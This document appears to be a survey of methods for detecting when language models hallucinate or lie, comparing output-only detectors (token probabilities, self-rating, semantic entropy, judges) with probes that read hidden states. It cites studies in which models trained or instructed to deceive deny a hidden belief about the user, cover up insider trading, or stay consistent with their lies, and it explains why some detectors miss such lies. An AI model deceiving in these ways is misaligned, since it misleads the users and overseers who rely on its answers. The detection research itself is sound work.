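# When White-Box Failure Detectors Outperform Black-Box Ones, and When They Do Not

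## What the detectors look for, what they may read, and how they are scored

A failure detector is a program that scores how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong or dishonest. A company might use the score to decide which answers a human should review, and an auditor might use it to look for signs of a hidden goal. Some detectors use only the model's output: its text, repeated answers to the same question, the confidence it states, or the probabilities it assigned to its words. White-box detectors read the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Reading these numbers requires access to the model's weights, the learned parameters that most developers of commercial models keep private.

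Whether the extra access is worth having is a practical question, because outsiders rarely get it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluators can only query a model and observe its outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that companies resist giving more access because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI argues that a model which holds a secret goal and always denies it may leave no evidence in its text, while its internal computation probably still represents the truth it conceals. The team also concedes that a detector can rely on the wrong internal signal and then fail on new material, so the argument alone does not settle how much the access helps.

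### An error and a lie

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. These answers are hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or have no support.

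The example of a lie comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, where Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a version of Qwen 3.6 27B to act on a hidden belief that its user is a woman. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it said it had no information about their gender. In its written reasoning, which the user would not normally see, the model said that it did know and should deny it.

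A birth certificate is enough to label the first answer, but no outside record can label the second, since the denial is false only because of what the model believes about the user. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference formally, using *T* for the truth, *B* for the model's belief and *S* for its statement. The model is inaccurate when *B* ≠ *T*. It lies when *S* ≠ *B* and it intends the listener to accept *S*. A model can thus know the facts and misreport them, or repeat something untrue in good faith. The paper classes a model as having no belief when its answers to neutral versions of a question disagree with each other, which is probably the case with the three birthdays.

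A detector built for one label can therefore be useless for the other. *Truthful AI* (2021) pointed out that a lie detector tests for a mismatch between statements and beliefs, so a system with false beliefs could say many false things without setting it off.

Researchers also differ on what counts as lying. Cooney and colleagues count any false statement that the model believes to be false and do not require intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, and exclude knowing falsehoods that lack this purpose. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, give an example that fits this description. Llama-3.1-70B, playing a portfolio manager, trades on an insider tip. When its manager asks whether it knew of the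 merger beforehand, it attributes the trade to market trends and technical indicators. Much of the deception lies in what the reply leaves out, which makes it hard to label by checking sentences one at a time.

The labels come from fairly simple procedures. For hallucination, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with reference answers and mark it as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, then drops the abstentions. For lies, Goyal and colleagues use transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection. In the portion they train on, a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

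Such labels contain mistakes. Cooney and colleagues examined another part of Liars' Bench, in which a model under pressure picks a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge. For Llama 3.3 70B, their automated checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the replies marked as lies and 13% of those marked honest. The checker also makes errors, but if the key is wrong, a reply marked as a lie may be a sincere and correct answer, and a perfect detector would lose points for classifying it as honest.

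### Three levels of access

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one and repeats the process. Li and colleagues call the three levels of detector access black-box, gray-box and white-box. A black-box detector can read only the output tokens. A gray-box detector can also read the probabilities, usually as logarithms ("log-probabilities"). A white-box detector can read all of this and the internal quantities from which the model derived those probabilities.

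Here, an "output-only detector" may read both text and token probabilities, since a provider can return either through an ordinary interface without releasing the weights. It may also read written reasoning where the provider shows it, so a language model that rates another model's reasoning and answer for deception is an output-only detector. This grouping somewhat overstates what outsiders can access, because many commercial interfaces return no token probabilities (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*).

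Papers use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, so readers can't rely on titles and abstracts to tell what access a detector had. Bouchard and Chauhan use "white-box" for scores computed from token probabilities alone. So does Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, who treats methods based on internals as a deeper tier of access. A white-box method that wins in either work therefore did not use the model's internals. The meaning of "grey-box" varies even more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it to include limited access to internal activations, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but not its weights. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) has "black-box" in its subtitle, but Cooney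 and colleagues, who rebuilt its detector, train it on log-probabilities.

### What there is to read inside

Nearly all current language models pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state or activation, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Any information this conversion discards is available only to someone with the model's weights. White-box detectors may read hidden states, and they may also use attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes, or gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an internal number changed.

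Llama 3.3 70B, a model that recurs in this research, has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so an answer of 100 tokens produces about 65 million numbers. A detector has to reduce these to one score. The common tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict "wrong" or "lie" from hidden states. Researchers must first choose which layers and tokens to give it. By default, Li and colleagues average the hidden states over the tokens of the answer. For one of the probes they test, Cooney and colleagues ask the model "did you lie?" and use only the hidden states at the token where it replies yes or no.

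### Whose text, and how far from the training data

A model produces hidden states for any text it is given, including text it did not write. In an own-text study, the detector reads the internals of the model that wrote the answer. Li and colleagues take this approach, generating fresh answers from every model they test. In a borrowed-text study, the answer comes from another model, a person or a ready-made dataset. Machine-learning papers call these settings on-policy and off-policy, respectively.

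Whether the model wrote the text itself affects what a good score means. When a model reads someone else's sentence, its hidden states may register that the sentence is false, which helps to catch errors, but they carry no trace of the writer's doubt or intention. Success on such text is therefore closer to fact-checking. Some detectors use both kinds of text. A well-known probe from Apollo Research, which Cooney and colleagues rebuilt, is trained on prewritten factual statements placed after instructions to be honest or to deceive, and then scores replies that the model wrote itself. Lie detection would have further uses if it did work on text the model didn't write. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* suggests inserting "yes" as the model's answer to a question about whether it had served the user faithfully, and checking whether that "yes" registers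 as a lie. The paper leaves open whether this is practical.

A trained detector's performance also depends on how closely the test examples resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues split each dataset 60/20/20 into training, validation and test portions, so they test their detectors on new questions similar to the ones used in training. Goyal and colleagues split their data by statement, so that no statement appears in both the training and test sets, and they add an out-of-distribution test with three kinds of lie that were absent from the training data. In one of these, a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful intent. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal nearly always has to work out of distribution too, with no labelled examples of that goal.

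### AUROC, and what it leaves out

Most of the studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right answers the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Comparing every wrong answer with every right one gives nine pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

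| | Right answer, 0.8 | Right answer, 0.3 | Right answer, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answer, 0.9** | higher | higher | higher |
| **Wrong answer, 0.7** | lower | higher | higher |
| **Wrong answer, 0.4** | lower | higher | higher |

The wrong answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how common failures are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors across datasets.

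A deployed detector needs a threshold, and failures may be rare, so two more quantities matter: recall, the share of failures that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of non-failures that it flags. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector in the table catches all three wrong answers but also flags a third of the right ones. If a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate is run on 100,000 replies that include 100 lies, it catches 95 of the lies and also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. About 9% of the flagged replies are then lies. For lies to make up roughly half of the flagged replies at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

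AUROC barely reflects performance in this region. Suppose a detector ranks 1% of honest replies above every lie and the other 99% below every lie. Its AUROC is 0.99, but in the stream above, a reviewer who works down from the highest score would read 999 honest replies before reaching the first lie.

The choice of threshold can also introduce error. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of replies in ordinary chat trigger the detector. When they rebuilt the Apollo Research probe, they found that the released code calculated its threshold from the pooled scores of individual tokens, whereas the written method used one average score per reply. Fixing this cut recall on one test from 96% to 73.2%. It would not have changed the AUROC, because the probe still ranked the replies in the same order.

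The two kinds of measure can also give different results on new material. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, the same type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, but its median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, was only 0.52. The probe's scores still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold carried over from ordinary chat separated the two barely better than chance.

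### A fair comparison

The value of internal access is how much it improves on the best output-only detector when both sides have the same data, labels and compute. The comparison should use the best detectors because averages over families of methods can hide a gap between their best members. In the results of Li and colleagues for Llama-3.2-3B, white-box detectors average an AUROC of 0.659, slightly below the 0.661 of text-only methods and the 0.665 of methods that use probabilities. Yet the best white-box detector reaches 0.75 and the best output-only one 0.69. That lead doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the best white-box detector is trained on hidden states while the benchmark's probability-based methods aren't trained at all. Unequal compute can instead favor output-only methods, since those that check whether repeated answers agree need several extra generations per question,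 while a probe can reuse the existing one.

Goyal and colleagues come closest to the comparison required. For each of four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, they trained small neural networks to spot lies, first from the reply text alone, then with a summary of its log-probabilities, and then with hidden states added one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. They varied the number of labelled transcripts and the size of the detector network separately from the level of access. The first layer of hidden states added 0.13 to AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More labelled transcripts did not fully make up for the lack of hidden states. Detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden states, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer.

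Those figures are for the kind of lie in the training data. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on the unseen ones. On one unseen kind, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, AUROC was highest when the detector could read log-probabilities and slipped as it gained access to hidden states. On the other two unseen kinds, more access generally raised AUROC.

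The experiment holds data, labels and network size equal, but its text-only detector is weak. That network received only a compressed tally of the tokens in the question and reply, without word order, which conveys far less than a capable judge model can get from reading a transcript. Goyal and colleagues describe such scores as lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources. The gain of 0.13 might therefore shrink against a better text-only detector.

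## How detectors work from outputs alone

Commonly used output-only detectors have more information than the token counts that Goyal and colleagues gave their text-only network. Most estimate how uncertain the model was about its answer from its token probabilities, its own rating of the answer, or how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. Another kind of detector, called a judge, is a language model that reads the answer and rates its content.

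### Token probabilities and perplexity

When a model has to guess, it usually spreads its probability over several tokens. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. If a model's training data covered Lionel Messi, "footballer" is an obvious way to continue "Lionel Messi is a". Many professions get similar probabilities after "John Smith is a" because no continuation is obvious, so the one the model picks is likely to be wrong.

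The simplest detectors turn these probabilities into one number. If an answer has *J* tokens and the model gave token *j* the probability *p*ⱼ, then:

average surprise = −(1/*J*) Σ ln *p*ⱼ

perplexity = exp(average surprise)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have an average surprise of 0.88 and a perplexity of 2.4. A higher value means a higher risk of error. Dividing by *J*, the number of tokens, keeps long answers from looking risky just because they contain more tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

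Averaging can also hide an error. If the answer above had 17 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, its perplexity would fall to 1.15. Manakul and colleagues therefore also test the largest single value of −ln *p* in a sentence, which would be 2.3 with or without the extra tokens. The choice between the average and the maximum matters for names, dates and amounts. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong answer that gives the date as 15 December 2021 instead of 15 December 2022.

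Other scores use the entropy of the whole distribution at a position, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measure it only at the first meaningful token of a short factual answer, which often determines the name the answer gives. Their confidence score is 1 − *H*/ln *K*, where *H* is the entropy over the *K* = 100 most likely tokens. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score did at least about as well as checking the agreement of ten extra samples, and used roughly one eleventh of the compute for generation.

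All these scores come from the original answer and need no further model calls, but they need an interface that returns probabilities. When Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the interface returned only one candidate per token, so they could not compute a useful entropy.

Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a model may split probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" without any uncertainty about the city. These scores also fail to flag a false answer when the model assigns a high probability to every token in it.

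### Asking the model about its own answer

A detector can also ask the model to check its work. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a method called P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model assigns to the first option. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses a yes/no version and rescales the two probabilities so that they sum to one:

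confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the confidence is 0.75 and the estimated risk of error is 0.25. The check requires one short extra call and access to token probabilities.

In its basic form, P(True) was poorly calibrated, meaning that its values did not match how often the answers were correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that the values were typically close to 50%. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. These additions require more computation. A prompt with up to 20 labelled examples, as Farquhar and colleagues use, also gives P(True) some supervision, which changes how to interpret a comparison with a supervised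 probe.

The main weakness is that the same model writes the answer and checks it. Kadavath and colleagues observed that models tend to find their own samples plausible, and that models of every size more easily classified answers written by smaller models. A false belief that led to the answer will often lead the model to approve it. Chauhan found that P(True) for GPT-4o did worse than guessing on a set of unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.33.

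Verbalized confidence is simpler still. The model states its confidence as a number. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) suggests, for instance, a number between 0 and 1 for how confident the model is that a statement is correct. The detector subtracts this number from 1 to get a risk score. The method works through any text interface, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that it needs no extra call if the model gives the number along with its answer.

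Early results on stated confidence were mixed. *DirEAG* (2026) describes a 2023 study that found it could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, and a 2024 study that found models were still often overconfident. Overconfidence is severe in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum value more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A detector can't rank answers that all have the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5.

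*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) attributes much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct, and suggests that training after pretraining may strengthen the effect. Developers can reward a model for stating accurate confidence, but this works poorly if the model almost always states the same number, because there are then few other values to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes supervised training beforehand to reshape the distribution of stated values.

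### Comparing several answers

Sampling consistency avoids asking the model for a rating. The premise of SelfCheckGPT is that facts a model has learned recur when it answers again, while invented details change. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages and then produce 20 further versions of each at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. They compared every sentence of the original with every new version. The score of sentence *i* over *N* versions is:

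*S*(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢₙ

*x*ᵢₙ is 0 if version *n* supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the check is inconclusive. If 15 of the 20 versions do not support a sentence and the other 5 do, the sentence scores 0.75.

In this variant, a language model does the checking. This takes 20 extra generations and, for a passage of about eight sentences, about 160 checks. A variant that needs less compute replaces the language model with a natural language inference model, a smaller program that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. Another variant counts words and short phrases across the versions of the passage and flags sentences that contain unusual ones. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) refines the word counting by grouping words with closely related meanings.

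Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced and Farquhar and colleagues developed further, measures variation in meaning directly. The detector samples several answers, ten in the later study, and groups them into clusters. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If *p*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*, then:

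semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

In the discrete version of semantic entropy, *p*(*c*) is the share of samples in the cluster, so the detector needs only text. The original version adds up the probabilities of the token sequences in each cluster. Li and colleagues also use token probabilities, so semantic entropy is a grey-box detector in their benchmark.

Suppose a model gets the birthday question from the previous section ten times, and its answers fall into three clusters:

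| Answer | Samples | *p*(*c*) | −*p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 15 June | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1 January | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. If the model instead gave the wrong answer "3 July" all ten times, there would be one cluster with *p*(*c*) = 1 and the entropy would be 0. Ten identical correct answers also give 0, so no entropy threshold can separate consistent errors from consistent correct answers.

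The detector uses compute to generate ten answers and to cluster them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the detector may have to check each pair in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues note that clustering takes little compute compared with generation, because a small inference model can do the checks and each new answer has to be compared with only one member of each cluster.

Semantic entropy scores the question rather than a particular answer. In the example, "3 July" and "1 January" both get 0.90, although the model gives the first more often. A detector that has to score one answer can use the share of samples that agree with it, here 0.6 for "3 July" and 0.1 for "1 January", much as Gabriel and Wang do for their comparison.

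Disagreement can also cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of a television service. The clustering put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so the correct answer looked uncertain. Other questions have several right answers. Pawar and colleagues cite a question about the number of jurors in a criminal trial, where the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

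Long answers are harder to check because they mix true and false claims, and one score for the whole text can't show which are which (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*). To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The number of model calls therefore grows with the number of claims.

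Consistency also becomes less informative as a long answer goes on. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and compared the first claim in each run of false claims with the rest of the run. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, which were almost four times as numerous. Chakrabarti's explanation is that a false statement becomes part of the context for everything after it, and the model's confidence soon returns to its usual level.

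### Errors the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues intend their method to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that sampling the model again could have produced a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The definition excludes misconceptions learned from training data, systematic reasoning failures and lies.

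Chauhan extends this into a grid based on whether the answer varies between samples and whether the model assigns the answer's tokens a high probability.

| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | "Drift": sampling consistency can detect it | "Entrenched": neither signal can detect it |
| **Low token probability** | "Confabulation": both signals can detect it | "Knotted": token probabilities can detect it |

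A judge can in principle detect errors in all four cells, and it is the only one of these methods that might detect the entrenched ones. The cell boundaries depend on cut-offs fitted to each dataset, so the grid is better for predicting which detector will miss an error than for counting kinds of error.

Models often repeat the same error across samples. In the seven datasets of Pawar and colleagues, the samples for hallucinated answers formed a single cluster in 39% to 99% of cases. The highest rate comes from financial texts with similar fictional names and numbers close in value, and may partly reflect coarse clustering. The study groups answers by the similarity of numerical representations of their text, which can be almost the same for answers that differ in one digit. *HACK* (2025) measured only hallucinations on questions whose answers the model knows, and found that 9% to 43% of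 them occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of such errors that combine high token probability with low semantic entropy.

Hybrid detectors try to recover some of these errors by combining token probabilities with meaning. One existing hybrid, CoCoA, multiplies the surprise of the chosen answer by its average dissimilarity to the other samples. Because it multiplies, its score is close to zero whenever the samples agree closely, even if the tokens had low probabilities. Pawar and colleagues propose TopK, which uses addition:

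TopK = average token entropy + variance of the samples' average log-probabilities

It can therefore stay high even when all samples mean the same thing. They also train two classifiers on labelled answers. The "gated" classifier uses semantic entropy when there are several clusters and token probabilities when there is only one. The "stacked" classifier always uses both.

Combining the two signals helps, but only partly. Among questions with a single cluster, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for non-hallucinated ones on six of the seven datasets. However, 21–56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the non-hallucinated median. The stacked classifier came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons, and it requires labelled examples from the target domain. If a model repeats a false answer and gives every token a high probability,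 neither signal helps a hybrid detect the error.

### Judges and the problem of lies

A judge doesn't depend on the first model's uncertainty. It receives the question and the answer, or a whole transcript, with an instruction to rate them. One scheme that Bouchard and Chauhan describe converts the verdicts "incorrect", "uncertain" and "correct" into 0, 0.5 and 1. With *m* judges, the confidence score can be the average:

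confidence = (1/*m*) Σ *v*ₖ

where *v*ₖ is the verdict of judge *k*. Each verdict costs one call, and the judge needs only text. A judge can flag an error that the first model would repeat a hundred times, provided that it doesn't share the misconception. Models trained on similar text often do, which is why Chauhan recommends a judge from a different provider. On his unanswerable questions, even such judges scored close to chance.

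Sampling consistency is a poor test for lies because it measures how much a model's statements vary, not whether the model believes them. If the model from the previous section that was trained to hide its belief about the user's gender denies having any information in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0 and the detector misses the lie. A sincere model that is unsure of a date has high entropy, so the detector flags its honest guess.

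Models can stay consistent with a lie. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers told models to deceive and then asked follow-up questions. With the instruction in its system prompt, GPT-4o gave 226 deceptive follow-up answers, 198 of which (88%) were consistent with its first lie. For OpenAI's o1, the figure was 263 of 349 (75%). These are later answers in one conversation rather than independent samples, so they are indirect evidence about semantic entropy. A model might also choose a different falsehood each time, in which case sampling would flag its answers, but only as uncertain.

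To detect a lie, a detector needs something to compare the statement with. Liars' Bench labels statements by comparing them with the model's usual answer or, in one setting that Goyal and colleagues use, with the model's established description of itself. Sampling the same prompt again provides neither of these. P(True) and verbalized confidence also help little, because a model that has just lied may also lie about whether its answer is true.

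A judge can check a model's statements against the rest of the transcript, which may include the instructions, earlier messages, tool use and written reasoning. When the simulated portfolio manager trades on an insider tip and later attributes the trade to market trends, the transcript contains both the tip and the explanation. Because a judge needs no labelled lies and can detect omissions as well as false statements, it is the usual output-only lie detector and the natural baseline for probes. *Caught in the Act* (2025), for example, compares its probes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which it prompts to score arguments for deception and explain the score. An investigator can also ask the model further questions and train a detector on its replies.

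The judge is weakest when nothing else in the transcript contradicts a lie. It can then rely only on its own knowledge and the style of the text, and style can mislead. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the explanations a Mistral model gave when it mistook deceptive texts for truthful ones. The most common reasons included an honest tone, expressions of emotion, and consistency. People wrote those texts, so the error rates may not carry over to lies by language models, but a model that lies fluently can produce all three of these features.

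## How detectors work from a model's internal state

Output-only detectors struggle to catch errors that a model repeats in every sample and fluent lies that nothing else in the transcript contradicts. White-box detectors look for signs of these failures in hidden states, attention weights or gradients. Researchers seldom know in advance what these signs look like, so most of these detectors learn them from examples. A supervised detector trains on answers that a person or a judge model has marked as right or wrong. A self-supervised detector trains on targets that researchers can compute from the model without knowing which answers are right. A label-free detector applies a fixed formula and needs no training, although researchers may still use labels to pick a layer or threshold.

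### The linear probe

The simplest supervised detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Building one takes five steps:

1. Collect answers from the model and label each one as right or wrong.
2. Choose a layer and a token, such as the last token of the answer.
3. Run the model on each question and answer, and save the hidden state at that layer and token. This gives one vector *h* per answer.
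4. Use most of the labelled vectors to find weights *w* that make the score *w*·*h* high for wrong answers and low for right ones.
5. Use the remaining labelled answers to set a threshold, for example one that flags 1% of the right answers.

A quick way to find the weights is to take the average vector of the wrong answers and subtract the average vector of the right ones. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and that there were six labelled answers:

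| Label | Hidden state | Score, 3*h*₁ − *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | (3, 1) | 8 |
| Wrong | (4, 2) | 10 |
| Wrong | (5, 3) | 12 |
| Right | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Right | (2, 4) | 2 |
| Right | (0, 3) | −3 |

The hidden states average (4, 2) for wrong answers and (1, 3) for right ones, so *w* = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). The scores average 10 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, and a threshold of 5 separates the two groups. A new answer with the hidden state (3, 3) scores 6, so the probe flags it.

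Logistic regression is the more common method. It turns the score into a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

With *w* = (3, −1) and *b* = −5, the new answer has a 73% probability of being wrong. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* to maximize the probability the formula gives the known labels. The resulting direction usually differs from the difference of means, because the answers closest to the boundary influence it most.

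Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, often more than there are labelled answers. A probe can then separate its training answers perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its score on answers it was not trained on is informative. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported an AUROC of 1.00 on the training passages, but between 0.825 and 0.92 on held-out passages from the same task.

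### Larger probes, and probes that read many layers

An influential early probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), replaces the linear probe's weighted sum with a small neural network. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes Azaria and Mitchell's original 2023 design. The network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a number between 0 and 1. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 1.1 million adjustable weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements about five topics, tested it on a sixth, and tried five layers of each model. They tested it on both text from other sources and statements the model had generated itself. When *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rebuilt SAPLMA, it gave the network the hidden state of the statement's last token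 and kept the best of six layers for each model.

A small neural network seems to detect hallucinations little better than a linear probe. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared the two on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets. Their AUROCs were within 0.01 of each other in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the natural-language datasets, the best layer was between the 13th and 18th of 32 for Llama and Mistral, and between the 19th and 25th of 28 for Qwen. Each new model therefore needs its own search for the best layer. That search should use labelled answers outside the test set, since picking the layer with the best test score inflates the result.

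Aiersilan's linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, while no sampling-based detector in the study exceeded 0.541. Aiersilan attributes the gap to the study's design, and it is not evidence that internal access helps. The datasets supplied a right and a wrong answer to each question. The probes read the model's hidden states for the supplied answer, but the sampling methods used only the question. How consistently a model answers a question can't show which of two supplied answers is wrong.

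Comparing detectors on the models' own answers is more useful. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues had five models answer two sets of factual questions and one set of reasoning questions. Their probe, CLAP, takes every layer's hidden state at the last token, compresses each to 128 numbers, and passes them as a sequence to a small transformer that learns which layers to weight most. The main output-only baseline was an entropy score computed from token probabilities.

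| Model | Token-probability entropy | Best last-layer probe | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.690 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.786 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.804 | 0.888 | 0.887 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.628 | 0.716 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.697 | 0.683 | 0.690 |

These AUROCs are for each model's most probable answer, averaged over the three tasks. CLAP was trained on both most probable and randomly sampled answers. Reading hidden states added 0.08 to 0.10 on four of the models and nothing on Llama 3.1 8B, the most recent Llama model in the group. Reading all layers instead of just the last added at most about 0.01. On randomly sampled answers, CLAP beat the entropy score on all five models, but by only 0.011 on Llama 3.1 8B.

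In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) found a larger gain from a detector that reads every layer of Llama-2-7B, but most of the gain came from a change in how the detector was trained. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, SAPLMA classified 60% of answers correctly from the last layer alone. A network that read the hidden states and the outputs of two components in every layer reached 63%. Its accuracy rose to 75% when its training also included a contrastive objective, which pulls the network's representations of correct answers together and pushes them away from those of wrong answers.

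The study's output-only results are harder to interpret because it counts an answer as predicted correct whenever its score exceeds 0.5. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an accuracy of only 31%, which can happen if most scores fall on one side of that cut-off. This accuracy does not measure how well the scores ranked the answers.

Another approach uses the way hidden states change between layers. At each layer, the attention component updates a token's hidden state with information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward component adds information stored in the model's weights. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimates which of these dominates by checking whether the update points towards the hidden states of the tokens that received the most attention. A poorer match gives a higher score, which suggests that the update relied less on attention and more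 on stored knowledge. Averaging the scores over tokens leaves one number per layer, so the final classifier needs fewer than 16,000 weights.

The ICR probe had a higher AUROC than SAPLMA in ten of twelve model-dataset combinations. In all twelve, it also beat the better of two output-only scores, perplexity and length-corrected entropy, by 0.02 to 0.16. The smallest gains were mostly on TriviaQA. Neither score groups answers by meaning, and the comparison doesn't include a judge, so a stronger output-only detector might narrow the difference.

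### Methods that need fewer labels

Labelling answers takes effort, and a probe trained on one set of labels may not suit another task. Researchers can instead train the probe to predict semantic entropy rather than correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) does this with logistic regression. Researchers calculate the semantic entropy of each training question, mark it as high or low, and fit the probe to predict that mark from a hidden state. With a cut-off of 0.5 nats, the birthday question, which has an entropy of 0.90, would count as high.

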